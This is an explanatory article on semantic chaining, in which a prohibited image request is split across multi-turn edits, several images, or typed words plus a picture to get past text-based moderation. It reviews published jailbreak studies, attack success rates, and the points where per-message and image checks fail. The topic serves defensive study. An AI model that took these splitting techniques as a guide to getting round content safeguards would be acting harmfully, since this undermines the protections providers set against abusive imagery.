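# Semantic chaining: how split requests get prohibited images past text-based moderation

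## Image generators that take instructions, and the checks around them

Semantic chaining is a way to get a prohibited image from a service by splitting the request across several steps or inputs, each of which looks permitted on its own. The image model combines the meaning of the pieces and generates the prohibited image. The security company NeuralTrust named the practice in a January 2026 report, but researchers had been measuring the same weakness since 2024.

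Semantic chaining exploits a limit of text-based moderation, meaning any check based only on words, whether the user or the model wrote them. Such checks suited the image generators of a few years ago, which accepted little besides text. Current generators also accept photographs, combine them and revise their own pictures over a long exchange. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) puts usage at 4 billion images a week across the company's products.

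### From text-to-image models to unified models

Older text-to-image models have one task, which is to turn a written description into a picture. A component called a text encoder converts the description into numbers, and another network uses those numbers to guide how it generates the picture, usually by starting from random noise and removing it in many small steps. In products that offered editing, users mostly marked a region of the picture for the model to fill in. Chatbots that produced pictures typically wrote a text prompt and passed it to a separate image model.

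This arrangement was convenient for moderation because the prompt was nearly everything the generator received. A check on the prompt could still misjudge the words, but it covered almost all the input that mattered.

A unified multimodal model reads and produces both text and images. *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for testing the safety of such models, sorts them by how they generate output. Some produce text and image tokens (the small units into which a model divides its data) one after another. Others start with a rough version of the whole output and refine it repeatedly. Hybrids write text token by token but refine pictures as a whole. In all these designs, the picture can depend on written instructions, one or more reference images and the conversation history. This shared feature matters more for moderation than the differences do, because a check that reads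 only the latest instruction has less information than the generator.

OpenAI made this change in March 2025, when it built image generation into its GPT-4o model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) contrasts the new model with the earlier DALL·E models, saying it could take images as inputs, transform them, and apply its general knowledge to what it drew. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Image Model Card* (2025) also describes Gemini 3 Pro Image, sold as Nano Banana Pro, as part of a family of "natively multimodal, reasoning models". In November 2026, Google moved its Google Pics editor to Nano Banana 2.1 (Gangwar, *Google Pics gets Nano Banana 2.1 for sharper text*, 2026).

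OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (April 2026) describes a new "thinking mode" in which the system reasons about a request, searches the web and can produce several images from one prompt. Some of an image's content may therefore come from outside the user's text and uploads.

The term "unified" describes these services' inputs and outputs more reliably than their engineering. OpenAI still describes sending a request to an image generation model, and Lee and colleagues tested "Gemini 2.5" using one Google model for images and another for text.

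### The four image tasks

Lee and colleagues define each task by the number of texts and images that go in and come out. Four of their tasks produce an image. To see how these four differ, suppose a service forbids any picture of a snowman wearing a red hat.

Making an image from text is the oldest task (T → I, where T is a text and I is an image). A user who wants the forbidden picture has to describe it. The prompt therefore conveys both the snowman and the hat, which gives a text check the information it needs to detect the request.

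Image editing takes a picture and an instruction and produces a new picture (I + T → I). Suppose a rule forbids images of a snowman in a red hat. If a user uploads a picture of a snowman and asks for a red hat, the instruction mentions only the hat, because the snowman is already in the picture.

Image composition makes a new image from two or more supplied images and an instruction (I + I + T → I). If a user supplies one photograph of a snowman and another of a hat, the instruction doesn't need to name either object. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image (Nano Banana 2)* lists a maximum of 14 images per prompt.

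Multi-turn editing means generating an image and then changing it through a series of instructions. The benchmark uses four rounds. The model generates the first image from text alone, and each later image from the previous image and a new text. For example, one round may add a snowman and another a hat, so no single instruction contains both.

Researchers describe requests like these as having split intent, because their full meaning appears only when the inputs are read together. Nearly all requests with this structure are innocent. People edit holiday photographs and put products on new backgrounds, and providers advertise this kind of editing. Google Cloud's *Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro)* recommends the model for "complex and multi-turn image generation and editing". A service therefore cannot treat a series of edits or a set of reference images as suspicious in itself.

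### What is prohibited, and what the user can do

A prohibited image is one that the provider's usage policy forbids. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (September 2026) lists the categories the company tests: sexual content, hate, violence and gore, extremism, self-harm, political material, abuse and wrongdoing, and other content, including religious figures and fabricated or compromising depictions of real people. Much of this is lawful in many countries, but OpenAI still forbids it. Other providers may prohibit different content.

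The law also prohibits some of these images, most clearly child sexual abuse material. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026) point out in *OpenAI’s Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* that possessing it is a crime in most of the world. In November, OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects such images. Rodriguez and colleagues welcomed it because platforms had until then relied on a very small number of classifiers whose makers disclosed little about how well the classifiers worked.

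Some images are prohibited because of the information they contain. Before releasing Images 2.0, OpenAI tested whether the model would produce infographics and other material that could help a novice make dangerous biological or chemical substances. It asked a bioweapons expert to review the results, and the expert found a limited number accurate enough to potentially help. OpenAI now applies an image-specific version of its biological safety policy to all inputs to and outputs from the image system.

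The user considered here has an ordinary account. They can send text and images through a chat window or the programming interface that developers use, and they get back a picture or a refusal. They cannot inspect or change the model's internals or switch off a check. People who download an open model and run it themselves can choose whether to install any surrounding checks. Lee and colleagues note that the open-source models generate output whether or not the request is safe.

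### One request on its way through the service

OpenAI has published a fairly detailed account of its checks, and the cards for Images 2.0 and 2.5 allow a reader to follow a request from typing to picture. (The company has since released Images 2.6, for which OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page lists a separate card.)

Before anything reaches the image model, an upstream check decides whether the request breaks policy. In April OpenAI described this layer as a set of text classifiers, programs that sort text into allowed and disallowed. By September it was using large language models to make the judgement. Refusing a request at this point saves the computation needed to generate the picture, but the check cannot examine a picture that does not exist yet. A check that reads only text also misses whatever is in the uploaded images, so in the snowman case it would receive only a request for a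 red hat.

When a request reaches the image system, a monitor checks it. OpenAI calls this monitor a safety reasoning model, a separate multimodal model trained to reason about content policies. It receives all the text and images that go to the image generation tool, and it blocks generation if any input violates policy. That wording doesn't cover a prohibited request split into inputs that are each harmless on their own. OpenAI's September card describes two protections that would close part of this gap. It lists a "combined analysis of input images and prompts" to detect malicious edits, and it says the monitor has been trained to reason about the intent of a prompt as well as about policy. The April card mentions neither, though its monitor may already have judged text and images together.

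OpenAI does not state in either card how much of the earlier conversation these checks receive. This hardly matters for a single edit, because the uploaded picture and the instruction arrive together, but it matters more over many rounds. The current picture retains what earlier instructions added, so a monitor that receives it has part of the history. The picture does not include the user's earlier words, which may be the best evidence of where the series of edits is heading.

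The generating model can also refuse a request, or draw something other than what the user asked for. It receives the instruction, the reference images and whatever part of the conversation the service supplies, so it may have more information than any other check that runs before the image exists. At that stage, it can only predict the result, because there is no finished image to inspect.

After the model generates the picture, the output image check examines it before the user receives it. At OpenAI, the safety reasoning model does this work too. Only this check has the finished picture, so it can examine the snowman's hat whether the user described it, uploaded it or added it in the third round of editing. Some rules depend on whether a realistic scene took place or whether the person in it agreed to appear, which the image may not show. The check also comes last, so the provider has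 already paid for the generation.

For biological risks, OpenAI adds an offline review in which advanced reasoning models and human reviewers look for patterns of misuse, and it suspends some accounts as a result. Such a review can cover a whole conversation, but it happens too late to block an image the user has already received.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* model card reports a range of safety evaluations and red teaming, in which testers try to make a system fail. Outside measurements of refusals provide some evidence about where Google's checks act.

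### Refusals by the system and refusals by the model

Lee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of refusal that may look the same to a user. In a system-level refusal, the service blocks the request and returns an error message or nothing. In a model-level refusal, the model itself writes a reply declining the request. The difference shows which part of the service stopped it. A system-level refusal is evidence about the filters, but it reveals little about whether the model would have drawn the picture without them.

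Lee and colleagues counted both kinds of refusal in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. When the task called for a text answer, GPT-5's refusals came mostly from the model and Gemini's mostly from the surrounding system. When the task called for an image, every refusal they recorded from either service came from the surrounding system. They suggest that the additional safety filters around image generation may explain this. If so, the models of that period did little visible refusing of image requests themselves, and protection depended on what information the filters received. The count is limited because an outside tester cannot tell from an error message which filter produced it, or whether the block came before or after the model had drawn the picture.

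Newer systems have a third outcome. OpenAI trains its thinking model to turn a harmful request into a safe one and carry that out, a method it calls safe completions. The user gets a different picture from the one requested, so a count of refusals would miss this outcome.

### How much each layer catches

OpenAI tested Images 2.0 with 3,112 prompts it had written to elicit prohibited images. It let the model generate images, and an automated grader decided which ones broke policy by the consensus of ten judgements. OpenAI then checked whether the prompt layer or the image layer would have stopped each prohibited image. Thinking mode produced so few prohibited images that OpenAI ran the same prompts through it again to collect enough. The "image layer only" row below is calculated from OpenAI's other figures.

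| | Instant mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Images that broke policy | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| *Share of those caught by:* | | |
| Prompt layer | 77.2% | 47.8% |
| Image layer | 87.3% | 76.9% |
| Prompt layer only | 8.8% | 10.6% |
| Image layer only | 18.8% | 39.7% |
| Neither layer | 3.9% | 12.5% |

The prompt layer alone would have missed almost a quarter of the bad pictures in instant mode and more than half in thinking mode. One possible reason for the difference is that a system that reasons and searches adds its own content, so the prompt becomes a poorer guide to the picture. Another is that thinking mode turns many obvious requests into harmless ones, so the remaining bad pictures may come from prompts that are harder to recognise. OpenAI's figures do not separate the two explanations. Each layer caught some pictures that the other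 missed, and in both modes about 99% of all generated images were either harmless or blocked.

The September card uses a different test set from April's, so the two cards' figures are not comparable. OpenAI reports that 1.09% of adversarial prompts to Sunburst, the larger of its two Images 2.5 models, led to an unsafe picture that no check stopped. The rate for Images 2.0 on the same prompts was 1.64%, but the difference was not statistically significant. The share of prompts that the moderation layers blocked varied greatly by subject. For sexual content, they blocked 89.1% of prompts, and 10.4% ended in a safe picture. For hate, they blocked 11.9%, and 87.7% ended in a safe picture.

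OpenAI warns that both sets of prompts are much harder than ordinary traffic. Neither card gives a separate figure for image composition or for requests that unfold over a series of edits, so the results show little about how the checks handle split intent.

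## Requests spread over a series of edits

A service that checks only the text of each message, one at a time, can miss a prohibited image produced over several edits.

### How every message can pass

Write a session as a series of messages m₁, m₂, …, mₙ. After the first image, each step has the form

xₜ = G(xₜ₋₁, mₜ)

Here G stands for the image model and xₜ for the image after step t. The rule is a test R on images, and R(x) = 1 means that image x breaks it. A per-message check gives each message a risk score c(mₜ) and blocks any message whose score reaches a threshold θ. A split request gets through when both of these conditions hold:

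c(mₜ) < θ for every message, and R(xₙ) = 1

The check may score every message correctly and still miss the prohibited image, because it scores each message separately and the rule applies to the image they produce together.

Lee and colleagues also grade their four-round editing test by the final image. They instruct the grading model to judge what the fourth image depicts, regardless of intent, and to use the earlier images only to work out what changed.

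Suppose a service bans pictures of a penguin wearing a crown. A user asks for a penguin on an ice floe, then for a sunset behind it, then for a gold crown on its head. Three kinds of check would handle the last request differently.

| Check | What it receives | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each message | A request for a gold crown on "its" head | Allows the request, which mentions no penguin |
| Joined messages | All three requests, in order | Blocks the request before the model draws the crown |
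| Finished image | A picture of a penguin in a crown | Blocks the picture after the model has drawn it |

In the last message, the word "its" stands for the missing half of the request. Ordinary users write this way too, because they can see the picture they are editing and don't need to describe it again.

A check on the joined messages covers both halves of the request, but it has to follow the edits in order and work out what the final picture will show. Searching for the words "penguin" and "crown" isn't enough. If the user had replaced the penguin with a seal before asking for the crown, both words would appear in the session, but the picture would be permitted. Like any text check, this one can also miss a penguin in an uploaded photograph.

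The output image check doesn't need the edit history, but it may fail to recognise a penguin that is small, stylised or half hidden.

Better editing models preserve more of what earlier requests added to a picture. OpenAI says that Images 2.5 lets users change a picture's setting, style or composition while keeping more of its details. This helps honest users, but it also makes a penguin drawn in the first round more likely to remain intact until the third.

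Researchers had studied decomposition before this kind of editing became common. Deng and Chen (2023), in *Harnessing LLM to Attack LLM-Guarded Text-to-Image Models*, broke the description of a picture into its visual parts, and Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, divided tasks between a strong model and a weaker one. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) define censorship of language models as a function that lets permitted strings through and replaces any other string with a permitted one, such as a refusal. They make the general argument that even if this function never makes a mistake, a user can collect permitted pieces in separate conversations and combine them into something prohibited. They conclude that providers should treat censorship as a security problem and use measures such as access controls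 and user monitoring.

In their scenario, the user combines the pieces where the provider can't see them, whereas in multi-turn editing the image model combines them and the provider has the result before the user does. Multi-turn editing is therefore easier to defend, provided that the service checks the resulting image.

### Why a stricter threshold does not help

Lowering θ until the check stops the harmful sessions doesn't work, for a reason we can illustrate with invented numbers. Suppose 100,000 sessions contain the sentence "Put a gold crown on its head". The picture shows a penguin in 50 of them and a permitted subject, such as a cat or a teddy bear, in the other 99,950.

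The check gives the sentence the same score every time, because the sentence is all it receives. If θ is above that score, the check allows every session, including the 50 harmful ones. Otherwise, it blocks every session, including the 99,950 harmless ones. Blocking the sentence at random half the time would stop about 25 harmful sessions and 49,975 harmless ones. That is 1,999 harmless sessions for each harmful one, the same ratio as blocking every session.

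A more accurate text classifier has the same limit. The best possible estimate from the sentence alone is that the session has a 0.05% chance of being harmful, so a sensible service would allow it. A large language model would do no better if it received only that sentence. A provider could block one rare sentence, but users can ask for a crown in countless ordinary ways, and the provider would have to block every request for a crown to cover them all.

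Only more information can separate the two groups. In the ideal case, a check that also reads the earlier messages finds the word "penguin" in exactly 50 sessions and blocks those. Real checks make mistakes, though, and the rarity of harmful sessions magnifies the effect of false alarms. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this point about systems that look for break-ins on computer networks. He argued that, under reasonable assumptions, the false alarm rate is what limits their performance. If a share h of sessions is harmful, and a check catches a share d of those while wrongly blocking a share f of the harmless ones, then

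share of blocked sessions that are harmful = dh / (dh + f(1 − h))

When h is as small as 0.0005, even a low f can outweigh everything else in the formula.

In *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories*, Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) tested a monitor that rereads all of a user's prompts whenever a new one arrives. It caught 97.3% of 110 harmful sessions and wrongly stopped 1.82% of 110 harmless ones. At those rates, the monitor would catch about 49 of the 50 crowned penguins and block roughly 1,800 harmless sessions. A ban on the sentence would block about 55 times as many harmless sessions, but even with the monitor, only one blocked session in 38 would be harmful.

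The 1.82% figure is probably too pessimistic for ordinary traffic. Leng and colleagues wrote their harmless sessions as near-copies of the harmful ones, with the same settings and characters, so that the monitor could not rely on superficial cues. The figure is also imprecise because it comes from only two mistakes in 110 sessions.

Providers of text models aim for much lower rates. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe the filters that Anthropic developed to stop its Claude models from helping with chemical, biological and similar weapons. An earlier version refused 0.38% of production traffic, which they say limited its viability. In a trial on live traffic, the new version flagged 0.05%. Nearly all of this traffic is presumably harmless, so the figures are close to false alarm rates. In the penguin example, a false alarm rate of 0.05% would mean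 blocking about 50 harmless sessions and at most 50 harmful ones. An image service has to enforce many rules at once, so each rule can cause only part of the false alarms that its users will tolerate.

Cunningham and colleagues also compared checks with and without context. Their older system used one classifier for the user's input and another for the model's output. The replacement judged the output together with the conversation that led to it. Paid testers found 13 serious weaknesses in the older system over 695,000 queries, and two in the replacement over 226,000. The rate per query fell by about half, although two cases are too few to rule out chance. The replacement cost about 50% more to run, though later changes made it cheaper.

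### Chain-of-Jailbreak

*Chain-of-Jailbreak Attack for Image Generation Models via Step by Step Editing* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) was an early study of how often commercial services failed when a request arrived as a series of edits. It appeared in the Findings of ACL, a computational linguistics publication, in July 2025. Wang and colleagues tested image generation through four chat models, OpenAI's GPT-4V and GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. The tests predate the March 2025 release of GPT-4o's built-in image generation, so the results are weak evidence about any current product.

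Human annotators wrote requests for harmful images in nine categories, such as violence and hate speech. Wang and colleagues kept 150 requests that all four services refused when asked directly. They turned each request into about seven two-step sequences, for a total of 1,070. They entered the sequences by hand on the services' public websites, using the default settings.

Three annotators judged each response by majority vote. A sequence counted as a success only if the service did not refuse and the resulting picture was harmful. When Wang and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge instead, the success rates differed from the human-judged ones by at most three percentage points.

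| Service | Success per sequence (1,070 sequences) | Success per request (50 requests) | Per-request rate if versions were independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 54.8% | 82% | 99.6% |
| GPT-4o | 62.3% | 86% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 32.5% | 62% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 27.6% | 60% | 90% |

The last column is a calculation from the first column of rates, taking seven versions per request.

The success rate for asking directly was zero because Wang and colleagues chose only requests that the services refused. The table therefore shows how often splitting worked on requests that the services already recognised as prohibited. The study leaves out the image generators Midjourney and Stable Diffusion because they accepted more than 85% of the requests outright, which left few refusals to get around.

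Wang and colleagues attribute their results to safeguards that focused on the current turn at the expense of the rest of the conversation, and that gave more weight to the user's words than to the picture those words would produce. They propose a defence called think-twice prompting, in which the model describes and judges the picture before drawing it. Their explanation fits the results, but they inferred it without being able to inspect the services' checks.

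Between 38% and 72% of the sequences failed, depending on the service. The published rates do not separate refusals from attempts to comply that produced something harmless by mistake, so a failure does not necessarily mean the safeguards worked. The distinction matters because only 19.3% of the test cases were purely pictorial. The rest involved written slogans, which an image model has to spell correctly before they can do harm.

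Leng and colleagues later found this effect in other models. In the sessions that Google's Gemini 2.5 image model completed, the images conveyed the intended hateful story 96.9% of the time in English and 64.3% of the time in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5 showed a similar gap. Both models followed Chinese prompts well enough but often garbled the Chinese text in the images, so the story was lost. The gap had disappeared in newer models from both companies. A service's attack success rate can therefore rise because its model draws better, even if its safeguards haven't changed.

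### One success among several tries

Wang and colleagues state in their abstract that splitting worked in over 60% of cases, but only one of the four per-sequence rates is that high. The per-request rates, from a comparison on 50 randomly chosen requests, fit the claim better. Wang and colleagues call this measure "seed-level", which presumably means that a request counts as a success if any of its versions worked.

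Counting this way raises the rate even when the service behaves exactly the same. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out the arithmetic. If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in K tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᴷ

An attack with a 1% chance of success per try has about a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, the number in one study. Researchers who examined that study argue that a one-try rate and a best-of-many rate measure different things and should not be compared to rank methods or systems.

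That objection applies to part of Wang and colleagues' comparison. They compared the per-request rates for splitting with the rates for five single-prompt methods. Splitting could succeed with any of about seven versions of each request, while each of the other methods apparently had only one. The per-sequence rates are fairer to compare. On the four services, in the order of the table, the best single-prompt method reached 14%, 12%, 6% and 8%. A single split sequence succeeded between 27.6% and 62.3% of the time, so splitting still did much better, though by a smaller margin than in the published comparison.

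Failures do not appear to be independent across versions of the same request. On Gemini 1.5 Pro, 27.6% of sequences succeeded. By the formula, seven independent versions per request would have given about 90% of requests at least one success, but only 60% had one. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap, because with 50 requests the margin is about 14 percentage points either way. Having fewer versions than average does not explain it well either, because Wang and colleagues made at least four versions of every request, and four independent versions would already give 73%. On the other three services, too, fewer requests succeeded than would be expected if versions were independent.

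The likely explanation is that failures cluster by request, with some requests failing in version after version and others succeeding in several. If 27.6% of requests always succeeded and the rest never did, the per-request rate would also be 27.6%, however many versions there were. The observed 60% lies between that minimum and the 90% expected if versions succeeded or failed independently. A rate of 60% would result if about 39% of requests never succeeded and each version of the remaining 61% succeeded 45% of the time, though the real distribution is probably less tidy.

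Chouldechova and colleagues saw the same effect in an experiment with Llama 2, an open language model from Meta. They sent it 100 harmful requests under many settings, 49 times each. The average chance of success on a single try stayed near 20% under most settings. The share of requests with at least one success varied much more, and was higher when the successes were spread thinly over many requests.

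Clustering suggests that some part of each service responded to the subject of a request, or to the picture, even after the wording had changed, though the data do not show which part. The data also show why testers should publish both the per-sequence rate, which estimates how often one attempt produces a prohibited image, and the per-request rate, which is closer to what a persistent user can achieve, since that user needs only one success.

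Wang and colleagues also report that longer chains succeeded more often. They took 50 two-step sequences that had failed, extended them by hand to between three and five steps, and found that the success rate rose with each added step. They suggest that dividing a request further hides its intention better. If so, a per-message check would have less to score in each message. Repetition could also account for part of the rise, because image services do not respond identically every time and some failed sequences would succeed on a second attempt without extra steps. Rerunning the original two-step versions as often as the longer ones would separate the two effects.

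### When no single picture breaks the rule

The formal statement above assumes that the final image contains the violation. Leng and colleagues studied sessions in which the user keeps every picture and the harm lies in the series instead. For example, an invented rule prohibits any series of pictures that shows a penguin stealing fish. The first picture shows a penguin beside a full fish stall. The second shows the same penguin, now rounder, beside an empty one. Each picture is permitted on its own, but together they tell the prohibited story.

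In this case the rule R applies to the whole set x₁, …, xₙ. An output check that examines each image separately has the same limitation as a text check that reads each message separately.

Leng and colleagues collected 55 such stories, nearly all of them hateful towards a social group, and wrote each as a session of two to five prompts. They tested five recent image models from Google and OpenAI, which failed to complete only 2.2% to 6.2% of the sessions. The services' safeguards may have stopped even fewer, because some of these failures could have been technical errors.

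They then tested whether existing moderation tools could recognise the finished stories, using 969 hateful sets of pictures and 990 harmless ones. The best specialised safety tool, an image classifier called Q16, caught only 34.9% of the hateful sets when the pictures were joined into one long image, and it wrongly flagged 8.1% of the harmless sets. OpenAI's Moderation API caught 7.3%, and a model called LlavaGuard caught none. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small general-purpose model from Google, caught 67.5% when given the pictures together in order, and it wrongly flagged 0.2% of the harmless sets.

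The monitor that caught 97.3% of harmful sessions from the prompts alone used this same Gemini model. The comparison is approximate because the test sets were different, though they came from the same 55 stories. But the gap of about 30 percentage points suggests that, for this kind of content, harm is easier to detect from the user's prompts than from the finished pictures. This is probably because users state in their prompts who the characters are and what they are doing, while someone looking at a picture has to infer it.

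The crowned penguin is the opposite case, because the finished image is easy to judge and the words need interpretation. A service that checks only the image or only the prompts will miss requests that the other check would catch. The joined prompts are also less informative when part of the story is in a picture. When Leng and colleagues assumed that the user had supplied the first image, they gave the monitor that image along with the prompts, and it caught 92.6% of the hateful sessions with no false alarms.

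## Requests divided between words and pictures

A user can also split the intent of a request within a single message. The text can identify which part of a photograph to change, while a second picture shows the change. Neither contains the full request, so the model infers it from the text and both pictures.

Suppose a service forbids pictures of a cat in a bow tie, and a user has a photograph of a cat in a plain collar. The user could type a request to replace the collar with a bow tie. They could write the same instruction on the photograph and type nothing. Or they could type only "the cat's collar" and add a second picture that shows the rest without words. The table shows how much of the request each kind of check receives.

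| Check | Typed in full | Written on the photograph | Split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typed words only | The whole edit | Nothing | "The cat's collar" |
| Typed words and any writing in the pictures | The whole edit | The whole edit | "The cat's collar" |
| All words and pictures together | The whole edit | The whole edit | The whole edit, in pieces |
| Finished picture | A cat in a bow tie | A cat in a bow tie | A cat in a bow tie |

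Text-based moderation fails on the split version for the same reason it failed on the penguin's gold crown. The text alone doesn't show that the request is prohibited, because a user who wants a harmless bell on the collar types the same three words.

### Harmless words on a harmless picture

Social media companies faced this problem before image editors did. *The Hateful Memes Challenge* (Kiela, Firooz et al., 2020) gives the example of the sentence "love the way you smell today" placed over a photograph of a skunk. The combination is insulting, even though the sentence is a compliment on its own and the photograph is inoffensive.

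Kiela and colleagues at Facebook AI built a set of 10,000 memes to test whether software could detect hate speech of this kind. A detector might score well just by learning which words often appear in hateful memes. To prevent this, they added "benign confounders", near-copies of hateful memes with either the picture or the words changed to make the meme harmless. For example, replacing the skunk with roses would make the sentence kind again. The test set was 40% near-copies and 50% hateful memes.

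A classifier given only the words was right 62.8% of the time, and classifiers given only the picture were right about 52% of the time, barely better than chance. The best model given both was right 69.5% of the time, compared with 84.7% for trained human annotators.

Software has since nearly caught up on this benchmark, but mostly through special training. In *Learn Before You Judge*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) started with a small open model that reads both text and images. Without extra training it scored 63.4%, about the same as the text-only classifier of 2020. Its score rose to 83.5% after they taught it background knowledge about memes and trained it on labelled examples, then on borderline cases. General-purpose models have also made many mistakes. The best one in *Small Cues, Big Consequences* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6, since superseded, scored 78.8% on a different set of 354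 memes. A check therefore needs both the words and the picture, but it may still fail to combine them.

*Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) describes a control for testing whether a safety check combines the request with the image. It uses groups of four cases. For example, a group could pair two scenes, a dry pavement and a frozen pond, with two requests, one to describe the scene and one for help practising cartwheels there. Only cartwheels on the pond are risky. A check that uses only the request scores cartwheels the same in both places, and one that uses only the scene scores both requests about the pond the same. Either check can pick out the risky case in at most half of the groups. A probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal values) that used both the request and the scene picked it out in 95.8% of them.

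### How image editors weighed words against pictures

In *Text-Aware, Vision-Blind*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured how much commercial image editors relied on the text and on the picture in a request. They paired each of 330 safe and 330 unsafe pictures, spanning 11 risk categories, with the same nine instructions. Three instructions were neutral, such as adjusting the brightness; three were protective, such as blurring sensitive details; and three were harmful. Because the instructions were identical, any difference in refusals between the safe and unsafe groups must come from the pictures.

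Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image refused 87.1% of the requests with harmful wording, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1 Mini refused 81.6%. When the wording was neutral and the picture unsafe, Gemini refused only 24.2% and GPT Image 1 Mini only 22.4%. When the wording was harmful, the picture made almost no difference. Gemini refused 86.9% of such requests with safe pictures and 87.3% with unsafe ones.

The low refusal rates for neutral edits may not be mistakes. As Yang and colleagues acknowledge, brightening a violent photograph may create no new harm, and people can reasonably disagree about whether a service should do it. These requests also don't split their intent between words and picture, because the picture is unsafe by itself. Still, the two services tested, both now several versions old, responded much more strongly to words than to pictures.

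Unsafe pictures raised the refusal rate for neutral edits by about 14 percentage points on Gemini and 16 on GPT. The effect was strongest for sexual content, where refusal rates for safe and unsafe pictures across all instructions differed by 41 points on Gemini and 46 on GPT. Yang and colleagues attribute this to mature nudity classifiers, which companies have used for more than a decade. For hate and illegal activity, the difference was close to zero or negative. Services can evidently judge pictures when a good classifier exists for the subject, but judging hateful and political pictures depends more on context.

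### Moving the whole instruction into the picture

A service whose checks depend mainly on typed words should refuse less often when an instruction appears inside the picture instead. Hou, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When the Prompt Becomes Visual*, using about 210 harmful edits on four commercial models. In one version the user typed the instruction, and in the other it appeared in the picture and the text box was left empty.

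The outcome depended on how often each service had refused typed requests. On Nano Banana Pro, the high-risk ratio (the share of requests that produce a seriously harmful image with the edit carried out) rose from 44.9% to 71.2%. On GPT Image 1.5, it rose from 42.0% to 54.1%. On two Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Edit and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5, it fell by about one percentage point. Those two had refused only 11% and 7% of typed requests, so there were few refusals to avoid.

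An instruction in a picture gets past more checks, which raises the high-risk ratio. But models misread some of these instructions and produced useless edits, which reduced the harm and lowered the ratio. They should misread fewer as they get better at reading pictures.

### The same edits presented in three ways

Hou and colleagues tested undivided requests. *When the Editing Intent Is Split* (Ye, Fan and colleagues, 2026) added requests divided between typed words and a second picture. Its 766 cases cover ten risk categories, including violence, self-harm, hate, medical misinformation and forged records.

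Each case has a source picture, a typed phrase that names something in it, and a second picture that conveys the change to make. Three human reviewers checked that the phrase identified its target without revealing the change, and that the three inputs together specified the complete edit but the second picture alone did not. Ye and colleagues revised or dropped cases that failed. An image model generated 659 of the source pictures, so the set may not resemble what people upload.

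The researchers tested four commercial and three open models. The open models had no safeguards and refused nothing, so their high-risk ratios, between 54.3% and 74.9%, depended on whether they could understand and carry out the edit. The commercial models' ratios on split requests were similar, from 62.0% to 74.0%. Their safeguards refused some requests, but the better-performing editors offset this by completing most of the edits they accepted. A language model that can read images judged the results. In a sample of 350 returned pictures, it rated 76.0% as high-risk, compared with 75.4% for human judges.

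Ye and colleagues then presented all 766 edits to the commercial models in three ways, keeping the source picture, intended result and generation settings the same. On OpenAI's GPT Image 2, the high-risk ratio was 16.0% when the user typed the instruction, 55.1% when the picture contained it and 62.1% when the request was split between the two. The last column of the table, calculated from the others, shows how much of the total rise occurred when the instruction moved from the text box into the picture.

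| Model | Typed | In the picture | Split | Share of the rise from leaving typed text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2 | 16.0% | 55.1% | 62.1% | 85% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 37.1% | 61.4% | 71.5% | 70% |
| Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro | 43.2% | 61.4% | 62.0% | 97% |
| Seedream-5.0-Pro | 50.2% | 73.6% | 74.0% | 98% |

On all four models, most of the rise came from taking the instruction out of the typed text. Splitting the request added 7 points on GPT Image 2 and 10 on Nano Banana Pro. On the other two models it added about half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. GPT Image 2 had the most room for a rise because it handled typed requests best.

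Moving from text to pictures raised Nano Banana Pro's high-risk ratio by similar amounts in both studies, 26 points in Hou and colleagues' test and 24 in Ye and colleagues'. The earlier version of Qwen produced high-risk images for 72% of typed requests, compared with 43% for the newer version. For Seedream, the share fell from 86% to 50%. Both companies may have strengthened their checks on typed text more than their checks on pictures. However, the two studies used different cases, so the drop may partly reflect a different mix of requests.

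Splitting requests weakened the safeguards on Qwen and Seedream, even though the high-risk ratio hardly changed. The attack success rate, which Ye and colleagues define as the share of requests that returned any image, was 17 percentage points higher on Qwen and 12 higher on Seedream than with the in-picture version. But the share that ended in a successful edit stayed almost the same, because more of the requests that got through ended in failed edits.

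### Separating the split from the pictorial cues

Unlike the in-picture version, the split version divides the request and conveys the change through pictorial cues instead of readable words. To separate the effects of these two differences, Ye and colleagues ran a further experiment on GPT Image 2 with 100 cases. They tested all four combinations and recorded the high-risk ratio for each.

| How the picture conveys its part | Whole request in the picture | Request split between text and picture | Difference |
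|---|---|---|---|
| Readable words | 27% | 29% | 2 points |
| Pictorial cues | 8% | 54% | 46 points |

Splitting the request made a very large difference with pictorial cues but no measurable difference with readable words, where the 2-point gap is well within sampling error for 100 cases.

With pictorial cues, GPT Image 2 returned an image for 61% of the whole requests and 57% of the split ones, so the refusal rates do not suggest that splitting hid the request from the safeguards. However, splitting raised the share of requests for which the image carried out the edit from 18% to 55%. The model usually failed to interpret fully pictorial requests correctly. A few typed words naming the target solved that problem and contained little that the safeguards would flag.

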